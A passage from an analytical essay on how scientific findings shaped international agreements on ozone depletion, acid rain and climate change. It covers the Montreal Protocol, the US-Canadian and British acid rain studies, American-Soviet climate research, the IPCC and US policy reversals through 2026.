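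Scientists still disagreed about the cause. Some proposed that winds were bringing up ozone-poor air from below, and others blamed nitrogen compounds linked to the solar cycle. Susan Solomon and colleagues suggested in 1986 that reactions on cloud particles enabled chlorine to destroy the ozone. In the polar winter, a ring of strong winds traps very cold air over Antarctica, and thin clouds form in the stratosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles convert stable chlorine compounds into forms that sunlight can break apart, so ozone loss begins when the sun returns in spring.

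In August and September 1987 an American-led expedition flew two aircraft from Punta Arenas in Chile into the ozone hole. If winds had caused the hole, the aircraft should have found low ozone in air that had risen from lower altitudes. If chlorine had caused it, they should have found much more chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the reactions above, wherever ozone was low. On the flight of 16 September the instruments recorded chlorine monoxide rising sharply just where ozone fell.

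Governments signed the Montreal Protocol that same day. The expedition released its preliminary findings about two weeks later. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group that NASA organised, officially concluded that chlorine from human sources was the main cause of the hole. Because this proof came after the signing, it cannot explain why governments agreed to the treaty.

The unexplained hole's effect on the negotiators is harder to judge. Benedick writes that they deliberately left it out of their discussions because nobody knew its cause. The political scientist Karen Litfin argues in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that it influenced them anyway, because it made a sudden, unforeseen disaster seem possible and strengthened the case for acting before the evidence was complete. Her account fits some of what delegates said in Geneva. The West German representative argued that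 proof of harm to health would probably come too late for effective action. The Würzburg scientists had asked for a way to respond quickly to unexpected changes. But neither mentioned Antarctica, and people had made the same argument about delay since 1974.

### Why governments signed

In April 1987 the American delegation wanted a freeze followed by scheduled cuts until only uses without substitutes remained. The European Community offered a freeze and a 20% cut. The Protocol required a freeze on CFCs at 1986 levels, a 20% cut from 1993 and a total cut of 50% from 1998. It also froze halons and gave developing countries a ten-year delay. The 50% figure was a compromise between the two sides, and no scientific finding supported that number in particular. The Würzburg models had shown continuing ozone losses under every option, including a 50% cut.

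Something besides the science must therefore have helped. No substitutes for the main uses were yet on the market. The Geneva scientists listed three candidates with little or no effect on ozone, including CFC-134a, but none was produced in 1985. DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had scaled back its search for substitutes in the early 1980s. In 1986 it said it could have them ready in about five years if regulation created a market, and it supported international limits. Negotiators were therefore giving up CFCs when industry expected to be able to replace them.

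Haas, whose theory of expert networks appeared in the opening section, gives scientists and sympathetic officials much of the credit for persuading DuPont and the American government to support limits on CFCs. In *Banning Chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), he argues that they convinced the company that the danger was real. A sceptic would answer that DuPont was protecting its business. The EPA was under legal pressure to regulate CFCs at home, and a treaty would at least put European rivals under the same limits. DuPont was also well placed to sell the replacements. Both accounts are plausible for 1986, because the science and the company's commercial interests both gave it reason to support limits.

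American trade pressure was more direct. Members of Congress had introduced bills to restrict imports from countries that did not control CFCs. In Geneva, the American representative said openly that the treaty should make it unprofitable for countries to refuse their share of responsibility, and the European Community itself proposed banning CFC imports from countries outside the treaty. The Protocol restricted trade with non-members in CFCs and, later, in products containing them, which gave governments a reason to join regardless of what they thought of the models.

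The United States also had unusually good reasons to act regardless of what others did. In 1988 the EPA estimated that the treaty's controls would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $1.4 trillion even if it acted alone, or $3.6 trillion if others joined. Most of the benefit came from preventing deaths from skin cancer. American leaders therefore hardly needed to know whether the Europeans believed the science, whereas a government giving up a weapon can rarely expect to benefit regardless of what others do.

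### The review clause

The two sides could accept a compromise partly because they had agreed to revisit it. The parties would review the controls in 1990 and at least every four years after that, and a panel of experts would report before each review. The Americans could expect later evidence to justify deeper cuts, and the Europeans to avoid cuts that proved unnecessary.

The April draft included one version in which the later 30% cut would happen only if a majority voted for it, and another in which it would happen unless two-thirds voted against it. The final text followed the second version, so opponents of the cut would have to persuade the others. Doubt about the science would therefore leave the deeper cut in place, whereas for most of the previous decade doubt had been a reason to do nothing.

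The Soviet Union needed a separate concession. Its delegates had objected to the 1986 baseline because their five-year plan already provided for new factories. The Protocol allowed a country to add the output of some new plants to its baseline. The country must have begun or contracted for the plants before 16 September 1987 and written them into national law before 1987. It also had to finish them by the end of 1990 and keep its yearly consumption below half a kilogram per person. Soviet scientists had accepted the findings in Geneva, but their government still asked for an exemption. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed on 16 September, and the Soviet Union followed in December.

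### What changed after the proof

The events of March 1988 are better evidence of scientific influence than the treaty is. On 4 March DuPont's chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts in CFCs. On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, which included a DuPont scientist, published its conclusion about the hole. After correcting satellite records against ground stations, the panel had also found that ozone over the populated northern latitudes had fallen by 1.7% to 3% since 1969. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Its commercial position can hardly have changed in those three weeks, though the treaty had already made it likely that its CFC business would eventually decline.

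Britain had been among the most reluctant European governments. It had set up its own Stratospheric Ozone Review Group, and Hansard (1987), the official record of Parliament, lists Farman and Jenkins, the British modeller at Würzburg, as members. That October, a minister said the group's first report showed that the Montreal measures would be "adequate to avoid any significant depletion", according to Hansard's *Ozone Layer*. In 1988 the group reported that emissions would have to fall by about 85% to stop chlorine from building up, and the government adopted that target. In March 1989 the European Community agreed to end CFC production by the end of the century.

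This comes close to meeting the opening section's strongest test of scientific influence, because an unwelcome finding changed the British government's position. It also provides some support for national assessments, since British ministers were listening to a British group. But the group used evidence it shared with scientists elsewhere, and British producers were by then developing substitutes, so the government's other interests had changed somewhat.

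The parties have strengthened the treaty several times. In London in 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000 and set up a fund to help developing countries comply. In Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for developed countries. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), CFC replacements that do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that this amendment will prevent 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

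### The ozone layer now

After the parties met in Kigali in November 2026, the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, announced that countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. Joint assessments, issued about every four years, still guide the parties. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) provides the executive summary of the newest assessment, and the full report is due at the end of the year. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the previous assessment, from 2022, projected a return to 1980 ozone levels by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

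One year's ozone hole is a poor guide to recovery. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest by area since satellite monitoring began in 1979. The Ozone Secretariat attributes its size mainly to an unusually strong ring of polar winds, and notes that ozone levels inside the hole were higher than in the worst years of the early 2000s. In *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025) used a statistical method to separate the effect of falling chlorine from this natural variation.

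Independent measurement also reveals emissions that governments fail to report. The Protocol exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found that far more escapes, enough to delay the ozone layer's recovery. Air measurements also show higher emissions of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, than countries report. At Kigali the parties asked their scientists to analyze this gap further, and encouraged but did not require governments to share emissions estimates based on such measurements.

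## Acid rain, where separate studies first divided governments

Damage to the ozone layer threatened every country, including those that made CFCs, but acid rain mostly harms whoever lives downwind. In the early 1980s Canadians blamed American power stations for killing fish in their lakes, and Norwegians and Swedes blamed British ones. These countries were on good terms, but in each dispute one country would pay for cleaner chimneys while another got much of the benefit. American and Canadian scientists examined the evidence together but wrote separate conclusions. Britain's power and coal industries paid for a study that three national academies ran, and it supported the Scandinavian complaint. Britain had promised its main emissions cuts before the study finished.

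### The American and Canadian work groups

Burning coal releases sulphur dioxide, which turns into sulphuric acid in the air and falls in rain as sulphate. Nitrogen oxides from power stations and vehicles form nitric acid. The most polluted rain in western Pennsylvania was about eight times as acid as natural rain, according to the Cato Institute's *Acid Rain*. Calcium in the soil can neutralise the acid, but thin soils on hard rock gradually lose their calcium. The acid then dissolves aluminium, which poisons fish. The same rain can therefore do very different amounts of damage to two lakes.

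On 5 August 1980 the United States and Canada signed a memorandum of intent to negotiate a treaty, and set up joint work groups to prepare its scientific and technical basis. The groups had until January 1982 and had to rely on existing information. Riordan, who worked for the EPA and co-wrote the work group's report on environmental damage, gives an American participant's account in *Acid Deposition*.

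The two sides agreed on much, including how much each country emitted, what controls would cost and how accurately models could predict the effect of cutting emissions. They also agreed that sulphur from the air had acidified a few hundred lakes in the United States and about 100 in Canada. But scientists had mostly studied places with known problems, and the two sides disagreed about whether to extrapolate from them to thousands of other lakes. The Canadians wanted to, because soils and rocks were similar across the region. The Americans refused, arguing that soils varied too much locally and that nearby smelters had polluted many of the lakes already studied.

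The other dispute was over how much sulphate lakes could tolerate. The Canadians wanted the group to conclude that limiting sulphate in rain to 20 kilograms per hectare a year would protect all but the most sensitive lakes. They had found acid lakes where more than 25 to 35 kilograms fell, and none where less than 20 fell. The Americans replied that some lakes in Norway and Sweden were acid with as little as 10 kilograms, possibly because more sulphur arrived there as dry gas and particles, or because the land neutralised less acid. They preferred to estimate how many lakes would be acid at each of several loads, from 10 to 40 kilograms, and let politicians choose.

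The Americans had the better scientific argument, since no single number could fit every lake. But it was a weaker argument for delay, because the Scandinavian evidence suggested that 20 kilograms might be too lenient. A range of loads also gave negotiators no figure to write into a treaty, and a lot of money depended on which figure they chose. Resources' *Breaking the Deadlock on Acid Rain Control* put the existing load at about 40 kilograms and the protective level somewhere between 10 and 30. It calculated that reaching 20 would take a 50% cut in emissions. If sulphate falls in proportion to emissions, as that calculation assumes, the other targets would require the following cuts.

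| Target (kilograms per hectare a year) | Cut in emissions | Reduction in projected US emissions for 2000 (million tons a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 25% | 6.7 |
| 20 | 50% | 13.4 |
| 10 | 75% | 20.1 |

In February 1982 Canada proposed that it and the United States both cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 50% by 1990. *Acid rain clouds US and Canadian relations* explains that the United States would have paid the larger share because more sulphur blew north than south. President Reagan opposed major new controls, and so did congressmen from midwestern states with high-sulphur coal, who put the cost at up to $4 billion a year. The talks broke down that year. In 1983 the group studying damage published its final report with separate American and Canadian conclusions on the sulphate limit, and each scientist's position matched his government's interest, as had happened with the seismologists in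 1959.

### What the American reviews found

Canada's Royal Society reviewed the work groups' reports for the Canadian government, and a panel led by William Nierenberg, director of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, reviewed them for the United States. The American review is the better test of scientific influence because the American government was the one resisting controls.

LitCharts' guide to Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway's book *Merchants of Doubt* describes the panel's members and conclusions. Nierenberg picked the ecologist Gene Likens, the fallout expert Lester Machta and Sherwood Rowland, who had helped discover the threat to ozone. Machta had co-written the work groups' report on atmospheric modelling, so he was partly reviewing his own work. Oreskes and Conway write that Nierenberg hated environmentalists, yet his panel called acid rain a serious problem and favoured cutting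 emissions. An appendix by the physicist Fred Singer, the only member chosen by the White House rather than by Nierenberg, suggested that there was not yet enough evidence to justify action.

The National Research Council, which carries out studies for the US National Academy of Sciences, also reported in 1983. It attributed 90 to 95% of North America's acid rain to human sources and found that acid rain would decrease in proportion to cuts in sulphur dioxide, according to The Harvard Crimson's *An Acid Reign*. The head of the EPA, William Ruckelshaus, had promised action by 1 August, but in mid-October he told a conference not to expect any soon.

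The American government, which opposed controls, had now twice received unwelcome advice from its own country's scientists, but it kept its policy and paid for more research instead. The budget of the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP), a ten-year federal study, rose from $17.4 million in 1983 to $85.6 million in 1987. Some of this money was well spent on a statistical survey of lakes and streams, which from 1984 addressed the gap that had stopped the Americans from extrapolating. But when NAPAP published its interim assessment in September 1987, critics complained that the executive summary differed in substance and tone from the scientific chapters.

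American policy changed in 1990, when Congress amended the Clean Air Act to cut power companies' sulphur and nitrogen emissions through economic incentives, as NAPAP's *Biennial Report to Congress* describes. Congress acted even though the research had not become more alarming. Edward Krug, a soil scientist who had worked on NAPAP, said the programme had found acid rain to be a nuisance rather than a catastrophe, and Reason's *Acid Test* (1992) argued that Congress had ignored this finding.

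Politics had changed more. George H. W. Bush, who wanted a clean air law, had succeeded Reagan in January 1989. That same month, George Mitchell of Maine, a state downwind of the Midwest, replaced Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a coal state, as Senate majority leader. Smith's *Brian Mulroney's Personal Diplomacy* recounts that the Canadian prime minister had also pressed both presidents. Canada and the United States signed an air quality agreement in 1991. Its preamble, which the Government of Canada's *Transboundary air* reproduces, cites the 1980 memorandum and a 1986 joint report by special envoys. The shared work was therefore still useful to diplomats once both governments wanted a deal.

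### A study paid for by the polluters

The Central Electricity Generating Board (CEGB), which ran the power stations of England and Wales, had a large research programme on acid rain. Its chairman, Walter Marshall, realised that critics in Norway and Sweden would distrust the results however sound they were. In March 1983 he asked the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, to run an independent investigation at the CEGB's expense. *The rationale, design and management of the Surface Waters Acidification Programme* (1991), by the programme's director, John Mason, records that once the Society and the CEGB had agreed the objectives, scope and scale, the Society would have full control and the CEGB would not interfere.

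The Surface Waters Acidification Programme (SWAP), run jointly with the Norwegian and Swedish academies, began that September. The state-owned CEGB and National Coal Board paid £5 million over five years, according to Hansard (1984). By comparison, the British environment department spent about £600,000 on acid rain research in 1983–84 (Hansard, *Acid Rain*). Some 300 scientists from 30 institutes took part in SWAP, according to the Royal Meteorological Society's *The Meteorological Office*.

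Nicholson (1984), in *Presentation on Acid Deposition*, a briefing for Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher from her government's chief scientific adviser, includes the four questions that the academies accepted:

1. What, besides acidity, determines whether fish can live in the affected lakes of southern Scandinavia?
2. Which features of the surrounding land keep the water fit for fish?
3. How far is acid deposition itself damaging those features?
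4. What would a given cut in sulphur do for the water and the fish?

The last question was close to the one that had divided the Americans and Canadians. SWAP's scientists could collect new evidence to answer it, whereas the work groups had been limited to existing evidence. *Royal Society Water Acidification Project (SWAP) Palaeolimnology Programme* describes how one team used lake mud to test rival explanations for acidification in all three countries. Microscopic algae called diatoms leave shells in the mud, and different species thrive at different levels of acidity, so the layers record when a lake turned acid. Researchers can compare that date with the growth of industry or with changes in land use.

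The sponsors had some influence over the questions at the start. The questions left out forests, although the CEGB offered to fund forest research if the academies saw a good scientific reason for it. The first question also suited a power company because it drew attention to causes other than acidity.

SWAP held its final conference in March 1990, and the prime ministers of all three countries came to the closing dinner. Thatcher, in *Speech to Royal Society Dinner*, said the programme had shown that acidification depended largely on the soil's structure and chemistry and on the path rainwater took through it. A minister's summary in Hansard's *Surface Water Acidification* was less comfortable for the sponsors, because it said SWAP and related British research had found a direct link between acid deposition, acid soil and water, and harm to wildlife, both in Scandinavia and in sensitive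 parts of Britain. Some lochs in south-west Scotland were already starting to recover as British emissions fell.

The minister also credited the research with developing the idea of critical loads, the amounts of pollution that particular soils and waters can take without damage. Governments could then set limits to suit each area's sensitivity, which avoided the American objection to applying a limit of 20 kilograms everywhere.

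### Whether the findings came in time

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1983 | SWAP begins |
| 1984 | Britain sets a target of cutting sulphur dioxide by 30% from 1980 levels by the end of the 1990s |
| September 1986 | Britain decides to fit equipment to remove sulphur dioxide at three existing power stations |
| November 1988 | Britain accepts a European directive requiring a 60% cut from existing large plants by 2003 |
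| March 1990 | SWAP holds its final conference |

The final results came three and a half years after the decision on the three power stations, so they cannot have caused it. Ministers already had evidence before then. On 22 May 1984 Thatcher told Parliament that the relationship between emissions and damage was "uncertain", and cited the new study as the government's response. Three days later Nicholson's briefing described the acidification of lakes as "fairly well understood" and named lower emissions as the long-term solution. The political scientist Maarten Hajer reports that analysts have accused Britain of using science as a "fig leaf" for inaction. Nicholson's briefing supports this charge on lakes, but forest damage was much more uncertain.

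Early results might still have influenced the 1986 decision. The environment secretary, Nicholas Ridley, later told Thatcher that damage to Norway's lakes and soils had been "a prominent consideration" in it. The catalogue entry for Thatcher, in *Environmental Affairs*, describes a letter to Marshall about "new evidence on acid rain" and a meeting with Norway's new prime minister. The entry does not show whether the evidence came from SWAP.

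Diplomacy may also help explain the timing. Ridley announced the decision on 11 September 1986, and Thatcher visited Norway that year. In December an opposition MP complained that despite this "much-vaunted" visit Britain had still not joined the countries pledging 30% cuts (Hansard, 1986). Norwegians also had reason to be unimpressed, because a minister estimated that the equipment would reduce sulphur deposition in Scandinavia by only 1 to 2% by 1997 (Hansard). Britain supplied about an eighth of the sulphur falling on Norway, and fitting the equipment at the three power stations would cut British emissions by about 14%.

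SWAP has a better claim to have influenced the 1988 agreement. In *Acid Rain*, a confidential minute that June, Ridley (1988) urged Thatcher to accept deeper cuts. The attached scientific summary mentioned SWAP and reported signs that sensitive soils were receiving about twice the sulphur they could tolerate in the long term. Research had also shown that damage within Britain was worse than ministers had thought. About 80% of the sulphur falling on Britain was British, so cutting emissions would help British lakes as well as Norwegian ones. Even so, according to the summary, the science had served to "underpin" decisions the government had already taken.

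Other considerations were at least as important. Britain was the only member state unable to accept the proposed targets, and ministers were preparing to sell the electricity industry. A Treasury official advised accepting the deal mainly because investors would then know what pollution controls to expect. An energy minister, who had read the same scientific summary, doubted that deeper cuts were worth about £1 billion.

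### What the sponsor could lose

SWAP is the clearest case here of a finding against its funder's interest, since the industry that paid for the research would have to pay for cleaner power stations if the result went against it. Charts in Nicholson's briefing put the investment needed for a 60% cut by 1995 at £1.4 billion, or 280 times the cost of the study. The American government also stood to lose from an unwelcome finding, but it chose its own members of the work groups and negotiated a treaty while the groups were still working. The CEGB instead handed control of the study to academies, including those of the countries complaining about it, which made it hard for either side to dismiss the result as the work of the other's scientists.

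The CEGB's sacrifice was smaller than it looks. As a state-owned monopoly, it could hope to pass the cost to its customers, and by 1988 officials thought the further equipment then under discussion would add no more than about 0.5% to electricity prices. The CEGB could also gain from the time the study took. The charts show that delaying a 30% cut from 1995 to 2000 would halve the investment required, from £600 million to £300 million, saving 60 times what SWAP cost. Marshall may well have wanted an honest answer, as Mason believed, but a company that only wanted to put off the expense would also have had good reason to fund the study.

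## Climate change, where agreement produced limited restraint

Scientists from hostile countries worked together on climate change, whereas acid rain had divided countries that were otherwise friendly. From the 1970s, American and Soviet climatologists compared their research and came to agree that carbon dioxide from coal, oil and gas would warm the planet. They did not agree that this would be bad for the Soviet Union. American and Chinese national assessments later forecast serious harm at home, and the two governments jointly announced climate targets in 2014. Even so, the world's carbon dioxide emissions have risen by about two-thirds since 1990, and in 2026 the American government repealed the legal basis for its own limits.

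### The American-Soviet working group

On 23 May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on environmental protection with eleven areas of joint work. Working Group VIII, which studied how environmental changes affect the climate, first met in Leningrad in June 1974. Mikhail Budyko, who later criticised the duplication in nuclear winter research, led the Soviet side, and Alan Hecht, a government scientist, was the American co-chairman. *Imagining climates past, present and future* (Oldfield, 2018) describes more than fifteen years of exchanges, workshops and joint publications. Both sides accepted that warming was inevitable if people kept changing the composition of the atmosphere.

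The Americans had hoped to learn from Soviet climatology, but concluded that it was at least a decade behind their own. The main weakness was computing. *Modelling the future* (Doose, 2022) reports that the best Soviet machine in 1968 was already about 90 times slower than an American one. The Soviet weather service did not buy its first supercomputer until 1985. Apart from the work on nuclear winter, joint research on computer models gradually ended because the Soviet side had too little to exchange.

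A shortage of computers made the Soviet climate forecasts more independent than the nuclear winter studies had been. Aleksandrov had used an American general circulation model, whereas Budyko's team developed a method that hardly needed a computer, which Budyko later called "the approach of poor people".

### Forecasting from warm periods in the past

Budyko's team chose three periods when the Earth had been warmer than it is now: a mild period several thousand years ago, the gap between the last two ice ages, and part of the Pliocene, several million years ago. They used pollen, animal remains and sea-floor sediments to estimate how warm and wet different regions had been. They then estimated when carbon dioxide would make the planet as warm as it had been in each period, and used that period's regional conditions as a forecast for that date. The Americans relied mainly on general circulation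 models instead.

The two methods agreed that the Earth would warm considerably and that the far north would warm fastest. The Soviet reconstructions showed high latitudes warming 2.5 to 3 times as fast as low ones, and an early American model showed them warming about twice as much as they would have without polar amplification. Because fossils and computer code are very different kinds of evidence, this agreement is stronger evidence than a match between two similar models.

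The agreement on the overall amount of warming is less independent. In 1972 Budyko forecast that the world would warm by about 2.25°C by 2070. Lapenis (2020), in *A 50-Year-Old Global Warming Forecast That Still Holds Up*, shows how the forecast worked. Budyko took 0.5°C of warming by 2000 from an international study, then assumed that growing energy use would raise the rate to 0.25°C per decade. Seven decades at that rate add 1.75°C. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, gave similar rates:

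| Forecast | Warming per decade | Warming from 2000 to 2070 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Budyko, 1972 | 0.25°C | 1.75°C |
| IPCC, 1990, emissions uncontrolled | 0.3°C (range 0.2 to 0.5°C) | 2.1°C (range 1.4 to 3.5°C) |
| IPCC, 1990, moderate controls | 0.2°C | 1.4°C |

The observed rate of warming from 2000 to 2019 was 0.25°C per decade, as Budyko had predicted. But he had drawn on a model by Syukuro Manabe, who worked in the United States, in which doubling carbon dioxide warmed the Earth by about 2°C. Budyko was also somewhat lucky, because he expected energy use to grow by 6% a year after 2000 and it grew by about 2.9%. Lapenis, a former student of his, argues that Budyko still got the proportional rise in yearly energy growth about right.

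### Rainfall and the prospect of benefit

The two methods differed most in their predictions of rain. Past warm periods had been wetter in most regions, so the Soviet scientists expected more rain, and they thought extra carbon dioxide would also help crops grow. Regional predictions from American models were less certain, and some showed drier summers in the middle of continents, where much of the world's grain grows.

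Critics had good reasons to distrust the Soviet rainfall maps. The data were sparse, and the older warm periods had different ice sheets and mountains. Some were also caused by changes in the Earth's orbit, which alter the seasons in ways carbon dioxide does not. Above all, past climates had thousands of years to settle. Oceans and ice sheets respond so slowly that a planet warming within a century may not resemble any earlier period.

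The disagreement mattered because it affected which countries were expected to lose from warming. Martin Parry, a British geographer who worked on the IPCC's first report, circulated diagrams showing that under Budyko's scenarios the potential wheat harvest rose sharply in the Soviet Union but not in the United States. A government that believed this could accept the theory of global warming and still have no reason to burn less coal. At a conference in Hamburg in 1989, Budyko reportedly called attempts to limit human influence on the climate a "crime against humanity", though his team did warn of much stronger warming further in the future.

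The forecast suited a government that wanted to use its coal, oil and gas, but Doose thinks the scientists probably did not produce it for political reasons. There is little evidence of how much it influenced Soviet policy.

### Two joint reports in 1990

In 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev asked American and Soviet scientists for a joint report on their climate research. MacCracken, Budyko, Hecht and Yuri Izrael, the head of the Soviet weather service, edited the result, *Prospects for Future Climate* (1990). It covered past climates, forecasts from both methods, and the effects of warming on water and farming in the two countries. The editors settled their dispute fairly easily. They included the evidence from past climates, and the Americans made sure the report included a warning that future conditions would be different.

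The IPCC, which published its first report at about the same time, could not settle for such a compromise. WMO and UNEP had set it up in 1988. Some historians believe that Washington wanted governments rather than independent scientists to control the process, and time to put off a decision on limits. The three working groups had chairmen from strategically important countries:

- John Houghton, head of the British Meteorological Office, led the group on climate science.
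- Izrael led the group on the effects of climate change.
- Frederick Bernthal, an American assistant secretary of state, led the group on how governments should respond.

Houghton believed that two different predictions would be useless to policymakers unless scientists said which was more credible. In November 1989 he held a meeting in Bath to discuss the Soviet method of using past climates as regional forecasts. Three Soviet scientists defended it, and all the other participants, who were American or British, questioned its data. Houghton's group then declined to use the method. The objections were sound, but politics also played a part. Parry had warned organisers that opponents of action would seize on the Soviet results.

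Izrael complained that the best scientists had not written Houghton's report, and his own group included the Soviet scenarios alongside the computer models. Yet he called climate change "potentially the greatest global environmental challenge facing humankind" in his preface to his group's report, IPCC (1990). The Soviet Union thus endorsed a general warning while its leading climate scientists still expected their country to benefit for a time.

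Budyko had also suggested using past climates as an independent check on the models, and scientists later did so. The US Geological Survey started a large project on the Pliocene that drew partly on his idea, and in 2007 the IPCC discussed the period as a partial guide to the warmer world that models forecast for the late 21st century.

### Approval by governments

Scientists write the IPCC's long reports, but governments approve each summary for policymakers line by line in a meeting with the lead authors. All the governments have to accept the wording, and the authors can reject any change that contradicts the full report. A government can't easily disown the summary later, because its own officials agreed to it.

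It also gives every government a chance to weaken the text. In 1995 Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted a statement that people were changing the climate. Delegates eventually agreed that "the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence". In 2014 delegates approving another summary removed charts that compared the emissions of richer and poorer groups of countries, because some governments feared negotiators would use the charts against them. The full report kept this material. The summaries are therefore good evidence of what nearly every government will admit, but they can leave out findings that would help decide who should cut emissions.

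### American and Chinese national assessments

American and Chinese scientists take part in the IPCC, but their governments have also commissioned their own assessments. A 1990 law requires the American government to report to Congress on climate change at least every four years. China published its first national assessment in 2006 and its second in 2011.

| Assessment | Main findings about harm at home |
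|---|---|
| China, 2006 | Without countermeasures, wheat, rice and maize harvests could fall by up to 37% in the second half of the century |
| China, 2011 | Grain output could fall by 5 to 20% by 2050, depending on how much extra carbon dioxide helps crops |
| United States, May 2014 | Climate change was already affecting every region, through heavier downpours, heat and rising seas |
| United States, 2018 | With high emissions, some sectors could each lose hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2100 |

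Neither country could expect the gains that Budyko had forecast for Soviet farming. The two sets of assessments were not very independent, because both relied heavily on the same international research and climate models. Qin Dahe, a former head of China's weather service, co-led the IPCC's science group for its 2007 report with the American chemist Susan Solomon. Still, each government had a warning from its own experts about its own territory.

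On 12 November 2014 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced their targets in Beijing. The United States would cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 26 to 28% from their 2005 level by 2025. China would aim for its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030, and would get about 20% of its energy from non-fossil sources by then. The announcement said that climate change was already harming both economies, but it credited this finding to the "global scientific community" and did not mention either country's national assessment.

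The assessments probably made the announcement easier, but there is little sign that they caused it. Chinese leaders were under pressure to reduce the smog from burning coal and wanted to use energy more efficiently. Obama had already proposed limits on American power stations and needed to show opponents at home that China would act too. The joint announcement also gave each government public evidence that the other took the danger seriously, which separate reports could not provide.

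### Why emissions kept rising

The IPCC warned governments about climate change in 1990. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry rose from about 23 billion tonnes that year to about 38 billion in 2024. China's emissions grew about fivefold over the same period, while American emissions were slightly lower in 2024 than in 1990. Russia's fell by almost a third, mainly because much of Soviet industry collapsed.

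Governments have shown some restraint. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions limits for rich countries but none for developing countries, and the United States never ratified it. A history of climate science by the American Institute of Physics calls the result "wholly insufficient". In Paris in 2015, nearly every government made a pledge, but each chose its own target and faced no penalty for missing it. The United States missed its 2025 target by several percentage points.

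Cost is the simplest explanation for the limited restraint. A few companies made CFCs and expected to sell substitutes, but in 1990 fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy and the alternatives were expensive. The benefits of cutting emissions also arrive slowly. An internal report by the oil company Shell (1988) warned that by the time anyone could detect global warming it might be too late to stabilise the situation, but also said that the likely timescale did not require immediate action.

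Free-riding makes the problem worse. Suppose cutting a tonne of carbon dioxide costs $50 and prevents $200 of harm worldwide, and one country suffers 15% of that harm. If it acts alone, it pays $50 to save $30. If every country cuts and this one makes 15% of the cuts, it pays an average of $7.50 for each tonne cut worldwide and still saves $30. It therefore gains from a general agreement, but gains more if others make the cuts without it. CFCs had posed no such problem for the United States, which expected to gain from limiting them even if no other country did.

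This was a serious obstacle. In July 1997, US senators who accepted the science and those who doubted it voted together, 95 to 0, against joining any climate treaty that set limits for rich countries but not for developing ones, or that would seriously harm the American economy.

Companies and campaigners also encouraged doubt. From 1989 to 2002 the Global Climate Coalition, which represented American oil, coal, car and power companies, questioned the evidence and lobbied against limits on emissions. This helps explain why climate science became a partisan issue in the United States, but it explains much less about China, whose government accepted the science while building hundreds of coal power stations to supply its growing economy.

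### The American reversal of 2025 and 2026

When the 2018 American assessment appeared, President Donald Trump said of its economic findings, "I don't believe it." In April 2025, during his second term, his administration dismissed the people writing the next national assessment, and that summer it took down the website that held the earlier ones.

In July 2025 the Energy Department published a report by five researchers whom the energy secretary, Chris Wright, had chosen for their doubts about mainstream climate science. They accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet, but argued that the warming would probably do less economic damage than commonly believed and that drastic emissions cuts could do more harm than good. On the same day, the EPA proposed repealing its endangerment finding, the 2009 decision that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. That decision gave it the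 legal basis to regulate emissions from vehicles and other sources.

The National Academies used their own funds to review the evidence and published the review that September. They concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate and that the evidence for it had since become stronger. The conclusion of the Energy Department's report suited the officials who had chosen its five authors, so the report was poor evidence that the danger was small. The Academies depend on government contracts for much of their income, so they had more to lose by contradicting the administration.

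The EPA repealed the finding anyway, in February 2026. States, cities and environmental groups are challenging the repeal in court. *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton, 2026), a blog post that supports the repeal, quotes their motion of 29 July. According to the motion, the EPA based part of its proposal on the Energy Department report, but presented a new analysis in the final rule and said it no longer relied on the report. By then, a federal court had found that the department's group broke transparency laws. If the motion is right, the agency replaced part of its scientific case without changing its decision, as sceptics of scientists' influence would expect.

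The EPA has since moved to undo other limits on greenhouse gases. In September 2026 Law360's *EPA's Policy Repeals May Spell Exit From Climate Regulation* reported that the agency was preparing a legal basis for abandoning climate regulation altogether, though the courts might not allow it. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates that ending the standards for cars and power stations would cost about $780 billion through dirtier air, in addition to climate damage.

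The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time on 27 January 2026. Earlier that month Trump had ordered the country's withdrawal from the IPCC and from the United Nations climate convention, the 1992 treaty under which the Paris Agreement was adopted. Leaving the convention takes a year from formal notice, so the United States cannot be out of it before January 2027. American universities have organised their own nominations of authors for the IPCC's next reports.

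China has not followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement. In September 2025 Xi Jinping promised to cut China's greenhouse gas emissions to 7 to 10% below their peak by 2035, and its carbon dioxide emissions were flat or falling slightly from early 2024 to the end of 2025. Chinese companies make most of the world's solar panels and batteries, so China now has commercial reasons to keep limiting emissions, whatever the US government believes about the climate.

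## What made agreement credible, and when restraint followed

Governments agreed to limit nuclear tests while estimates of the harm from fallout were still very rough. They have done far less about climate change, although the science is much firmer. What makes leaders believe a finding therefore seems to differ from what makes them act on it. The five cases suggest several conditions for each, though none holds every time.

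| | Fallout | Nuclear winter | Ozone | Acid rain | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
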